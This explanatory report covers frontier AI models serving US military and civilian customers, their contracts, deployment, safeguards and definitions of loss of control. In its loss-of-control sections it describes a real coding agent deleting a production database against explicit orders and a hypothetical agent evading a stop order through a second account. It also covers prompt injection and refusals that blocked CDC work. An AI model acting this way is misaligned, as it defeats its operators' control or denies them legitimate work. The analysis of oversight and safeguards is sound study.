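# Frontier AI models that serve military and civilian customers at once

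## What the models are and what losing control of one means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One company's frontier model may draft a tenant's letter to a landlord and an intelligence analyst's report on the same day. Claude, the main commercial product of the US company Anthropic, is used for both kinds of work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), treated as undisputed that US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. If soldiers, spies and tenants all rely on one model, whether the military and civilian risks of losing control of it still differ depends largely on what people mean by "the same model" and "the same risk", and both phrases are less clear than they seem.

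### From base model to product

Developers build a model by setting up a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units, and running a training program that adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. The model's behavior comes from this training, not from instructions that developers write line by line. The connection strengths, called weights, are numbers, so anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

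*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research guided by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces the base model. In post-training, developers refine the base model for particular uses. They may train it on examples from one field, such as radiology, or reward desirable outputs and penalize undesirable ones. This stage needs less computing power but a lot of human labor. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives a company reason to make one base model and sell it many times.

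Suppose a company makes two products from the same base model. It trains one copy further on everyday correspondence and sells it as a writing assistant. It trains another copy on intelligence reporting, loosens its refusals on weapons topics, and sells it to an intelligence agency. The two products are variants of the base model. Their weights started out identical, and the further training changed each set by an amount that outsiders usually cannot determine.

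A government office may also buy the general commercial model instead of a special variant. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency, was using the commercial Claude, although Anthropic already had a separate line, Claude Gov, for national security customers. So "government" and "military" are different categories here, and customers in either may use the same version as the public.

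The weights run within a deployment context, which includes the instructions, tools, permissions, data, users, monitoring and network. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction when they call GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Two offices can run identical weights inside very different systems. One might give the model a mailbox and a company credit card, while the other gives it only a text box.

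The mailbox turns the model into an agent, a model with tools that carries out many steps without instructions for each. An agent can send an email, change a record or run code itself, while a model that only returns text needs a person to act on it. All large language models can produce output that diverges from their trainers' goals, and the court noted that this risk grows when a model works as an agent with little or no supervision.

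### What counts as losing control

Loss of control, in the sense most useful for comparing military and civilian settings, means that an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Other definitions are looser or stricter. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared a range of definitions and found no consensus.

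A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a loose definition of loss of control, which covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives the fuller wording, which lists possible sources including deception, self-replication and resistance to changed goals. Bengio and colleagues use a much stricter definition, reserving the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They also report wide disagreement among experts, some of whom consider such scenarios implausible while others think they could lead to human extinction.

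Whether an incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. In one case, a coding agent wiped an entire production database, the live data on which a business runs, after its users had explicitly told it to change nothing. Stix and colleagues note that the European definition arguably covers this case, while the strict one does not because people regained control easily. The case is borderline under the middle definition, because nobody stopped the deletion in time but people had no trouble stopping the agent afterwards.

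Their own proposal sorts events by degree. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as human extinction would be. They put the upper limit of a deviation at about $1.4 billion in economic losses, a figure adapted from a 2011 US homeland security assessment.

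The evidence for this scale is thin. Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They used this estimate to measure both how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to interrupt, so their graph cannot show a severe but brief scenario. The estimate is an especially poor guide for military use, because an agent that leaked one informant's name would do almost no economic damage.

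The degrees are still useful because they allow for small and partial losses of control. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, expects loss of control to emerge gradually rather than all at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can lose control to AI that is far below superintelligence. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, one party can have control while another party in the same situation has lost it.

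That point matters for shared models because at least two parties are responsible for them, the developer that trained the weights and the agency that runs them. In 2025, the model refused some of the CDC's prompts because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. In the meantime, the agency had somewhat less control, in Chin and colleagues' sense, than it wanted, while the developer had as much as before. The case shows that "those responsible" may want different things from one model, though few people would call it an AI loss-of-control incident.

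The armed forces also use "loss of control" in older senses. Stix and colleagues found US defense documents that apply the term to an adversary seizing an autonomous or nuclear weapon, to lost or stolen information, and to interference with command and control. None of these requires an AI system to do anything unintended, so an officer and an AI researcher could agree that loss of control is the main worry while thinking of different events.

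### Misuse and ordinary error

In misuse, a person directs the harm, while in ordinary error the model gives a wrong answer that someone can correct. Two hypothetical customers, a supply office on a military base and a company that manages rented flats, both use a model that can read their records.

A sergeant in the supply office has the model search personnel files for material to use against a colleague who filed a complaint. An employee of the letting company has it write false arrears notices and pockets the payments. Both cases are misuse. The model does what its user asks, so the remedy is to deal with the user.

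The model also makes ordinary errors. On another day it puts a wrong delivery date into a summary of spare-parts orders, and a clerk checks the order and corrects the date. At the letting company it cites the wrong clause of a lease, and the manager catches the mistake before the letter goes out.

Suppose the supply office tells an agent to sort a backlog of parts requests, and the agent starts approving them. An officer orders it to stop, but approvals keep going out through a second account that the agent opened earlier, and the staff don't find and close that account until the next afternoon. The office has lost control of the agent on a small scale. The wiped database is a real civilian case that comes close to this.

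These boundaries are not sharp, and agents blur them further. The wrong delivery date was harmless because any action had to go through a clerk. If an agent had permission to cancel shipments overnight based on that date, the same mistake might be impossible to correct by morning. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with agents in general, a failure can cause harm directly, with no opportunity for a person to intervene. People can therefore lose control of a model that has no hostile or even strange goals. Stix and colleagues list malfunction as a possible trigger alongside misalignment, the condition in which a system's behavior conflicts with what its developers or users intend.

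Misuse can also involve loss of control. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them carries them out. The attacker is misusing the agent, and the agent is acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it, perhaps without their noticing.

The definition of losing control excludes cases where a government orders surveillance and the model carries it out as ordered. The order may be wrong or illegal, but nobody in that chain of command has lost control of the model, so any dispute is about how the model is used.

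### Three senses of "the same risk"

The claim that military and civilian users of a shared model run the same risk may mean that one fault could cause failures in both settings, that failure is equally likely in both, or that it would do equal damage in both. Evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the other two.

Military and civilian copies of a model could fail from a common cause, such as a flaw learned in training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have seen the difference during training. Such a flaw is stored in the model's weights, so every exact copy has it, whoever the customer is. Variants may keep or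 lose it, depending on their further training. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents that share a base model or tools may fail in correlated ways, though they add that evidence from deployed systems is still limited.

Equal probability is a much stronger claim. In their account, loss of control requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. Capabilities and propensities come largely with the weights, but the environment does not. The relevant features of the environment are how critical the connected systems are, which channels the AI system can reach, and which actions it has permission to take.

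A little arithmetic makes the gap visible. Leaving other causes aside, for any one setting:

P(loss of control) = P(fault in the weights) × P(loss of control, if the fault is there)

If two customers run the same weights, the chance that the weights contain a serious fault is the same for both, but the chance that the fault leads to loss of control depends on the setting. In a made-up example, the weights have a 20% chance of containing such a fault. If present, it leads to loss of control within a year in 10% of cases where an agent has broad permissions, and in 0.5% of cases where a person approves every action. The yearly risks are then 2% and 0.1%, a twentyfold difference. Either the military or the civilian customer could be the one that grants broad permissions and so faces the higher risk.

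Consequences also vary separately, since the same command may delete a table of old newsletters or a table of blood supplies. Losing control of a model in civilian use can be as serious as losing control of one in military use. Bengio and colleagues name energy grids, financial systems and cloud platforms as critical environments, and most of those are in civilian hands. Stix and colleagues class military deployment as high-stakes, along with critical infrastructure and AI research. But much of the work in a defense ministry is routine, such as memos and travel claims, and an agent that garbles those does little harm.

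A shared model, then, makes the claim about causes plausible from the start. The claims about probability and consequences need evidence about each setting.

### Networks and authorization levels

The network is a large part of that setting. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, separates unclassified networks from classified ones. Some systems are also air-gapped, which means they have no connection to outside networks and people move data in and out by hand. An air gap limits what a runaway agent can reach. It also slows repairs, because administrators have to bring in and install every update manually, according to TechTarget's *air gapping*.

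A company's cloud service needs an authorization before an agency puts its data there. FedRAMP is the federal program for these authorizations, and its High level is for the government's most sensitive unclassified data, according to FedRAMP's *Understanding Baselines and Impact Levels* (2017). Rules that FedRAMP released in June 2026 introduced lettered classes, and High corresponds roughly to Class D.

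The Department of Defense adds its own Impact Levels. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from the department's information systems agency (DISA), sets them out. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but not for release either. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, as well as unclassified national security systems. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret, and only clouds that stand alone or connect to Secret networks qualify. Anything above Secret falls under other rules.

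The department chooses a level by the kind of information and the damage if that information leaked, changed or became unavailable. These criteria concern data security, so an agent with the coin fault could run on a Level 6 cloud that met every requirement.

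## How commercial models entered US defense and intelligence use, 2024 to 2026

Commercial models reached classified US networks quickly. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's rules still banned military use of ChatGPT. By that November, a rival model, Claude, was running in an environment cleared for Secret data.

### The companies change their rules

In January 2024, OpenAI rewrote its usage policy, the contractual list of uses it forbids, and removed "military and warfare" from the list. The new policy kept a general ban on using the service to harm people, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. A supply sergeant could now use ChatGPT for paperwork. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules, and that some national security work fit its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

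In June 2024, Anthropic made exceptions to its policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance.

Meta's license for Llama, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, also prohibited military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for the United States and some close allies. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model. The license had not prevented that, because a downloaded model runs without help from Meta.

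Google was the last of the four. In 2018, after employees protested its work on drone footage for the military, it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) treats the OpenAI and Google changes as a sign of how far the industry has strayed from its public commitments. That interpretation fits Google's change better than that of OpenAI, which kept a weapons clause. Both companies changed contract terms, which have no effect on a model's weights.

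### Three partnerships in late 2024

In May 2024, Microsoft told Bloomberg News that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, which still had to test and accredit it. Three announcements followed at the end of the year, and in each the model reached the government through another company.

Meta came first, opening Llama on November 4 to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI. Amazon and Microsoft would host it in their secure clouds, but Meta did not name a specific military network. Meta said Oracle was using Llama to process aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults sooner, and Scale AI was training it further for tasks such as planning operations.

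Three days later Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced an arrangement to give US defense and intelligence agencies access to Claude. Palantir, a data analysis company with many defense contracts, put the Claude 3 and 3.5 models into its AI platform, which ran on Amazon's cloud in an Impact Level 6 environment. Agency staff could use Claude to find patterns in large bodies of data and to review documents. The agencies were customers of Palantir, which was itself Anthropic's customer.

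On December 4 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a company that makes drones and other military equipment. The two companies planned to use OpenAI's models to improve defenses against hostile drones by helping operators detect and assess approaching aircraft and respond in time. They would train the models on Anduril's data about drone threats. This was the closest of the three projects to combat, but it was still a plan, and the companies did not say which network the models would use.

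All three accounts come from companies with a commercial interest. Fortune (2024) reported in November that most of the military's work with generative AI still seemed to consist of small projects and tests, much of it on routine office tasks.

### The $200 million awards

In 2025 the Defense Department began dealing directly with the developers. On July 14, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the department's work on data and AI, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "each with a $200M ceiling" (CDAO 2025). Sources disagree about when OpenAI's award began. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* puts it in June, as does OpenAI's own announcement, while The Intercept dates all four original agreements to July.

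The ceiling is the most the department could spend under an agreement. The department committed just under $2 million when it signed the OpenAI agreement, according to its award notice. The four awards would total $800 million only if the CDAO exercised every option, which Breaking Defense noted was not guaranteed. Even the maximum was small compared with the companies' civilian business. Spread over two years, $200 million is $100 million a year, or 1% of the $10 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI reported in June 2025. The department was buying access to existing models that civilian customers and investors were paying for.

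Each award was a prototype "other transaction" agreement, which The Decoder describes as a flexible contract outside the standard federal procurement rules. The department pays a company to build and test something new. If the prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the department can move to a production contract without another competition. Buying under the standard rules can take so long that a model may be out of date before the purchase is complete. Those rules also exist to protect the buyer, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls the department's newer ways of buying technology faster but riskier.

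The companies were to prototype "agentic" workflows, in which AI agents do the work. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet* describes the aim as systems that read classified data, reason across it and make recommendations inside platforms the department already had. These included Advana, its main data analysis platform, and Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers battlefield and intelligence data and helps staff pick out targets.

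The CDAO was also providing several companies' general-purpose models to the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, which run operations in a region or field. It did so through an Army service powered by the contractor Ask Sage. The department was therefore using more than one commercial model before any of the four prototypes existed.

The contracts were not public until The Intercept sued for them and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Besides buying software, the department could give the companies test data and briefings on military missions to help them develop their technology. In return, the companies would brief the department on their models' performance, comment on its AI strategy and join its staff in simulated crises. Under all four contracts, the models were expected to undergo "iterative refinement" for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and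 autonomous systems.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better. The reason given in the contracts is that developers can anticipate the next models. Both points can be true, because the people who know most about an unreleased model usually also want to sell it. The documents show what the companies promised, but not how much of it they did.

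### Offers to the whole government

A month after the July awards, the same companies offered their products to federal agencies at nominal prices. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged the terms. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to executive-branch agencies at $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, and extended the offer to Congress and the courts. Google followed with Gemini for Government at 47 cents per agency.

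These were mostly products for unclassified office work, and the buyers ranged from health agencies to courts. The prices were a poor measure of the products' value, but they removed cost as a reason for an agency to wait. They also gave the companies many new users who might be reluctant to give up the tools when the offer ended.

### GenAI.mil

The Department of War began its own mass rollout on December 9, 2025, with GenAI.mil, an internal web portal for commercial AI models. The portal's first product was Google's Gemini for Government, according to the department's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*. More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors were eligible to use the portal, which handles unclassified work up to Impact Level 5.

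Many staff learned of the portal from a pop-up on their screens that read "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in his office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. In a message quoted by Joint Base San Antonio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to start using the portal in their daily work at once and to treat AI as a "teammate". Five of the six military branches made it their main AI platform, while the Coast Guard was building its own tool, Ask Hamilton.

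ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil later. The department signed an agreement in December 2025 to add xAI's models, and OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that ChatGPT would be added. Both went live on August 31, 2026. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), work on a version for controlled information had started in February, and OpenAI had expected to finish in early July. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department had also planned to add Claude. Its dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use ended that plan.

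The new products are ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. Grok for Government is branded Starshield AI because SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, now runs xAI's business. The department describes ChatGPT Mil as bringing "a familiar commercial experience" into its secure environment. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil keeps its data inside that environment and that OpenAI does not train its models on that data.

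#### How many people use it

The department's usage figures don't all measure the same thing. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in June 2026 that 1.5 million of 3.5 million people were "using AI every day", up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). But official releases count unique users, meaning everyone who has logged in at least once.

Figures from May suggest that daily use was much rarer. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts since launch, or about 44 prompts per person in just over five months. A million of them had joined by early February, so the typical user probably sent a few prompts a week. A minority may have used the portal constantly while many others tried it once.

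Growth then slowed over the summer. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported 1.7 million users in early July, and the Department of War gave the same rounded figure on August 31. Less than four weeks later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed the figure in the title to the department's top AI officer. The jump came just after ChatGPT and Grok arrived, which may explain it. The department may also have changed how it counts users. All of these numbers come from the department, and logins do not measure how much useful work people did.

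#### What people use it for

Most of the known tasks are ordinary office work. Early users told reporters that the portal was good for memos, slides and paperwork for military awards, though some doubted that it could do much more, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. The department expects ChatGPT Mil to help with planning, policy, logistics and administration. Its examples for Grok are supply chain management and market research by purchasing staff. One official told Nextgov that he preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text.

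In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets staff build their own agents for unclassified work, according to the company's announcement (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). The CDAO later said that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in the portal's first six months. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads a task force that builds AI tools with military units, told an industry conference that one agent had cut a cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk reported his figures, but no outsider appears to have checked them.

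In September a US official described GenAI.mil very differently. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes the official as saying that it could not connect to an inbox, gave other software no way to call the models, and did not let the official build agents. The official paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous account, and the official may not have had access to the agent-building feature. The word "agent" may also cover different things. A saved set of instructions that answers questions about travel rules could count as an agent in the department's statistics, but it is very different from a model that uses tools to carry out many steps. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how much freedom to act the department has given its models.

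### Classified networks in 2026

GenAI.mil is separate from the classified networks, which have different models and contracts. Claude was one of the few commercial models available on those networks for more than a year, largely through Palantir's Maven system, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Claude's first classified work was reading documents, but The Intercept cites a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command later used it in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

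Early in 2026 the department set out to extend the four prototype agreements to classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. Claude was already on classified networks through Palantir, so Anthropic's refusal to sign a new direct agreement did not itself remove the model.

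OpenAI's agreement followed immediately. An amended contract dated February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military users, including at combatant commands. The amendment extended a two-year prototype deal that the department had already been expanding that month (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). xAI also reached a deal. Google followed in late April with an agreement that allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a report by The Information cited in Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*.

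On May 1 the department announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The department later added Oracle, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*, so some accounts count eight. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and "Impact Level 7". DISA's published scale stops at Level 6, and Level 7 seems to refer to networks above Secret.

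Not all of the eight companies that signed were supplying a new frontier model. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter here mainly because they run the secure clouds that host other companies' models. Nvidia was offering its open Nemotron models, whose workings the department can inspect and modify. Reflection, a startup, had not yet released a model when it signed. Some of the agreements may have changed little. OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had announced two months earlier, and Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) notes that Amazon and Microsoft had long worked in classified settings.

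Michael defended the larger group of suppliers by saying that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". This is wrong for the whole department, since Gemini was on GenAI.mil and other models were available through the Army service, but it is closer to the truth for Maven. His underlying point, that a department with a single supplier is stuck if that supplier falls behind, doesn't depend on the quarrel with Anthropic.

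On September 10 Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude. He said the Maven work had moved months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael was in charge of the change, so he had an incentive to present it as a success. A federal judge had ruled against the government's measures in August, but the migration continued while a second case was pending.

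The table gives the main routes by which each company's models reached defense and intelligence users. It leaves out the GSA offers, which covered the whole government.

| Company | Date | Product | Route | Network | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | November 2024 | Llama | Contractors and cloud providers | None named | Not among the eight classified-network signatories |
| Anthropic | November 2024 | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Palantir, on Amazon's cloud | Level 6 | About 90% of classified work moved off Claude by September 10, by Michael's estimate |
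| Anthropic | July 2025 | Prototypes | CDAO agreement | Classified extension sought in 2026 | Talks on the extension failed |
| OpenAI | December 2024 | Models for defense against drones | Anduril | None named | Unclear |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | Prototypes | CDAO agreement | Extended to classified networks in February 2026 | ChatGPT in use in Maven |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | ChatGPT Mil | GenAI.mil | Level 5 | In use |
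| Google | July 2025 | Prototypes | CDAO agreement | Extended to classified networks in April 2026 | Signed; extent of use unclear |
| Google | December 2025 | Gemini for Government | GenAI.mil | Level 5 | In use |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | July 2025 | Prototypes | CDAO agreement | Extended to classified networks in 2026 | Grok in use in Maven |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | August 2026 | Grok for Government | GenAI.mil | Level 5 | In use |
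| Nvidia and Reflection | May 2026 | Open models | Agreements with the department | Levels 6 and 7 | Signed; extent of use unclear |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | May 2026 | Mainly cloud services | Agreements with the department | Levels 6 and 7 | Signed; Microsoft and Amazon already worked on classified systems |

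## What the military and civilian versions of a model share

ChatGPT Mil, Grok for Government and Claude Gov are named after products that anyone can buy. How much else they share with those products varies from one part of the system to another. The base weights are the core of a deployed model, and the other parts are further training, standing instructions, safeguards, the usage policy, hosting, and the tools and data the model can access. A developer or customer can change one part without changing the others. Claude Gov is the best documented of the military products because Anthropic and the government went to court over it. Most of the public information about its competitors comes from press releases.

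### Base weights

Shared weights are easiest to verify for Llama. A defense contractor and a hobbyist who download the same release have identical weights, and they could confirm this by comparing the files.

Claude's early government use was probably much the same. In 2024 Anthropic made two of its ordinary commercial models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, available to US intelligence agencies and on GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government customers. *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes changes to the company's contract terms but none to the models.

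Less is known about what Claude Gov shares with commercial Claude models. The Defense Department has used Claude Gov since March 2025, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California described it as a set of dedicated models for national security users. Anthropic calls the models custom-built and has not named the base model behind them. Training a leading base model costs so much that the company probably didn't make a separate one for a few agencies, but this is an inference. Even if it is right, outsiders don't know which commercial Claude model is most similar to Claude Gov, or how much the two now differ.

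It is just as unclear whether the products on GenAI.mil have the same weights as their commercial versions. A defense official told Nextgov that ChatGPT Mil was "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model", which could mean that its weights are different. But the official was explaining why controlled information cannot go into the commercial service, and running a second copy of the same weights in a government cloud would also keep that information out of it. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* calls the ChatGPT and Grok products "custom variants", but neither the department nor the developers have said whether the customization changed the weights.

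### Further training and the CDC's refused prompts

According to Anthropic, Claude Gov refuses less when it handles classified material, understands intelligence and defense documents better, is more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interprets cybersecurity data better. The company gives no figures for any of this. The change in refusals is the most relevant here because it affects which tasks the model will do. A commercial model might sensibly decline to work on a document marked secret, since a member of the public should not have it, but intelligence analysts read such documents as part of their job.

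Anthropic trains its public models to follow *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the values and behavior it wants from them. In the preface, Anthropic explains that it wrote the document for its "mainline, general-access" models and that some specialized models don't fully fit it, but doesn't name them. Claude Gov may be one of them. If so, the public has no equivalent statement of how Anthropic wants it to behave.

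According to the same document, Anthropic's current understanding is that training Claude on even a narrow behavior often has broad effects. In its example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does the person no good, might learn more generally to put covering itself ahead of helping. By the same reasoning, training a model to refuse less in one area could alter its behavior in others. Nobody has shown publicly that this happened to Claude Gov, and Anthropic says the models went through the same safety testing as all its others. But the same tests may not be enough for a different job. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic said it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

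OpenAI says all the models it gives the department have had safety training. It is unclear whether the company trains the military versions further. Biddle reported that the department had asked OpenAI for AI that would rarely refuse, but the request is not evidence of what OpenAI delivered.

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts at the CDC, which shows how the choice of version can affect an agency's work. The prompts are not public, but a disease agency presumably asks about dangerous pathogens, and a developer has good reason to make a public model cautious about those. Anthropic's fix was meant to make the model fit the agency's "mission and expertise", a phrase the court quoted from the company's evidence. In an email exchange with the Defense Department between December 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic described the problem as "now almost resolved".

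Government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident as a reason to distrust Anthropic. The court was not persuaded, finding no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent, or was unhappy with the repair. In a related case, a federal appeals court in Washington gave such evidence more weight. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges counted it against Anthropic that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, very likely the CDC. The department had argued that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths.

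The CDC incident supports the government's point about dependence, because the CDC had not chosen the refusals and needed the developer's help to remove them. A military customer of a closed model could be in the same position. But the incident is weak evidence of how often Claude Gov refuses, because the CDC was using a different version and Anthropic had built Claude Gov partly to reduce refusals.

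Civilian agencies may since have gained access to Claude Gov. The district court describes an August 2025 agreement to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government, although Anthropic had said that only users in classified environments could have it. But the Department of Veterans Affairs called its product "Claude for Government", so the court may instead have treated two products with similar names as one.

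### Standing instructions

Standing instructions are text that the model receives before a user's first message. They can give it a role, a tone or a list of topics to avoid without changing its weights. Anthropic's constitution distinguishes between the company's own guidance, instructions from the "operators" who build products on Claude, and requests from users. For Claude Gov, the operator would be the department or a partner such as Palantir. Neither has published its instructions, and those for the GenAI.mil products are not public either.

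Users can add their own standing instructions. ChatGPT Mil lets staff save custom versions of the assistant for repeated jobs, and Grok for Government has reusable "playbooks". Two offices on one base could therefore give the same military product quite different instructions, just as two companies could with the civilian version.

### Safeguards

According to the district court, the commercial Claude has three protections: alignment training to make the model follow human values and intentions more reliably, safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time, and a usage policy that users must accept. Claude Gov has only some of these protections. The court did not say how much of the alignment training carries over, but it was specific about the safeguards.

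On the commercial service, safeguards can detect what Anthropic considers harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. If a customer asks for help with a nerve agent, a safeguard outside the model might stop the exchange even if the model would have answered. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score and records it. The monitor cannot intervene or affect the model's behavior, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If an analyst sent Claude Gov the same request, only the model's training could prevent an answer. Someone in the government or at a contractor could read the scores afterwards, but it is not publicly known whether anyone does.

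These facts rest largely on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The court treated them as undisputed because the government offered no evidence against them. The declaration is weaker evidence than an independent inspection, but the government had a strong motive to contest it, and its lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the department's testing in their own argument. The court used the declaration as background when it reviewed the department's reasoning, but said its conclusion about that reasoning did not depend on it.

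OpenAI describes almost the opposite arrangement for classified networks. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said it would run the safeguards itself and keep full discretion over them. They include classifiers, programs that sort a model's inputs or outputs into allowed and suspect, which OpenAI would update over time. Engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved. OpenAI said this would let it check independently whether the department was keeping to the limits on use. Other developers, by contrast, had weakened their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, according to OpenAI.

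The court's description of Claude Gov partly supports that criticism. But OpenAI published its account while answering critics, the day after reaching a deal that its rival had refused. The account also doesn't say what happens when a classifier flags a request. The system might block the answer, alert an engineer, or only keep a record, as Claude Gov does.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company has more technical influence over a running military system than Anthropic has. This complicates the case against Anthropic, because Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, had warned that Anthropic might disable its model or change its behavior during a military operation. A company that runs and updates live safeguards is better placed to do that than one that has handed over a copy of its model. The department could reply that it trusts OpenAI, and by the summer its lawyers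 were arguing mainly about trust.

Less is public about the safeguards on GenAI.mil. OpenAI says its models there have protections in both the model and the platform, and Nextgov reports that the portal's versions of ChatGPT and Gemini both have added security functions. Security functions that keep intruders out may not block harmful requests from authorized users, so these statements don't show whether the safeguards against misuse match the civilian ones.

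### Usage policy

Anthropic has loosened its rules for Claude's government users in stages. Its 2024 exceptions let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, for example to uncover human trafficking or sabotage campaigns, but kept the ban on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, according to the district court, the policy for the Defense Department's platform partners allowed offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare throughout.

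The policy is contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it on the department and cannot directly see how the department uses the model. If an office broke the surveillance ban, Claude Gov would keep working unless its training led it to refuse, and Anthropic might never find out.

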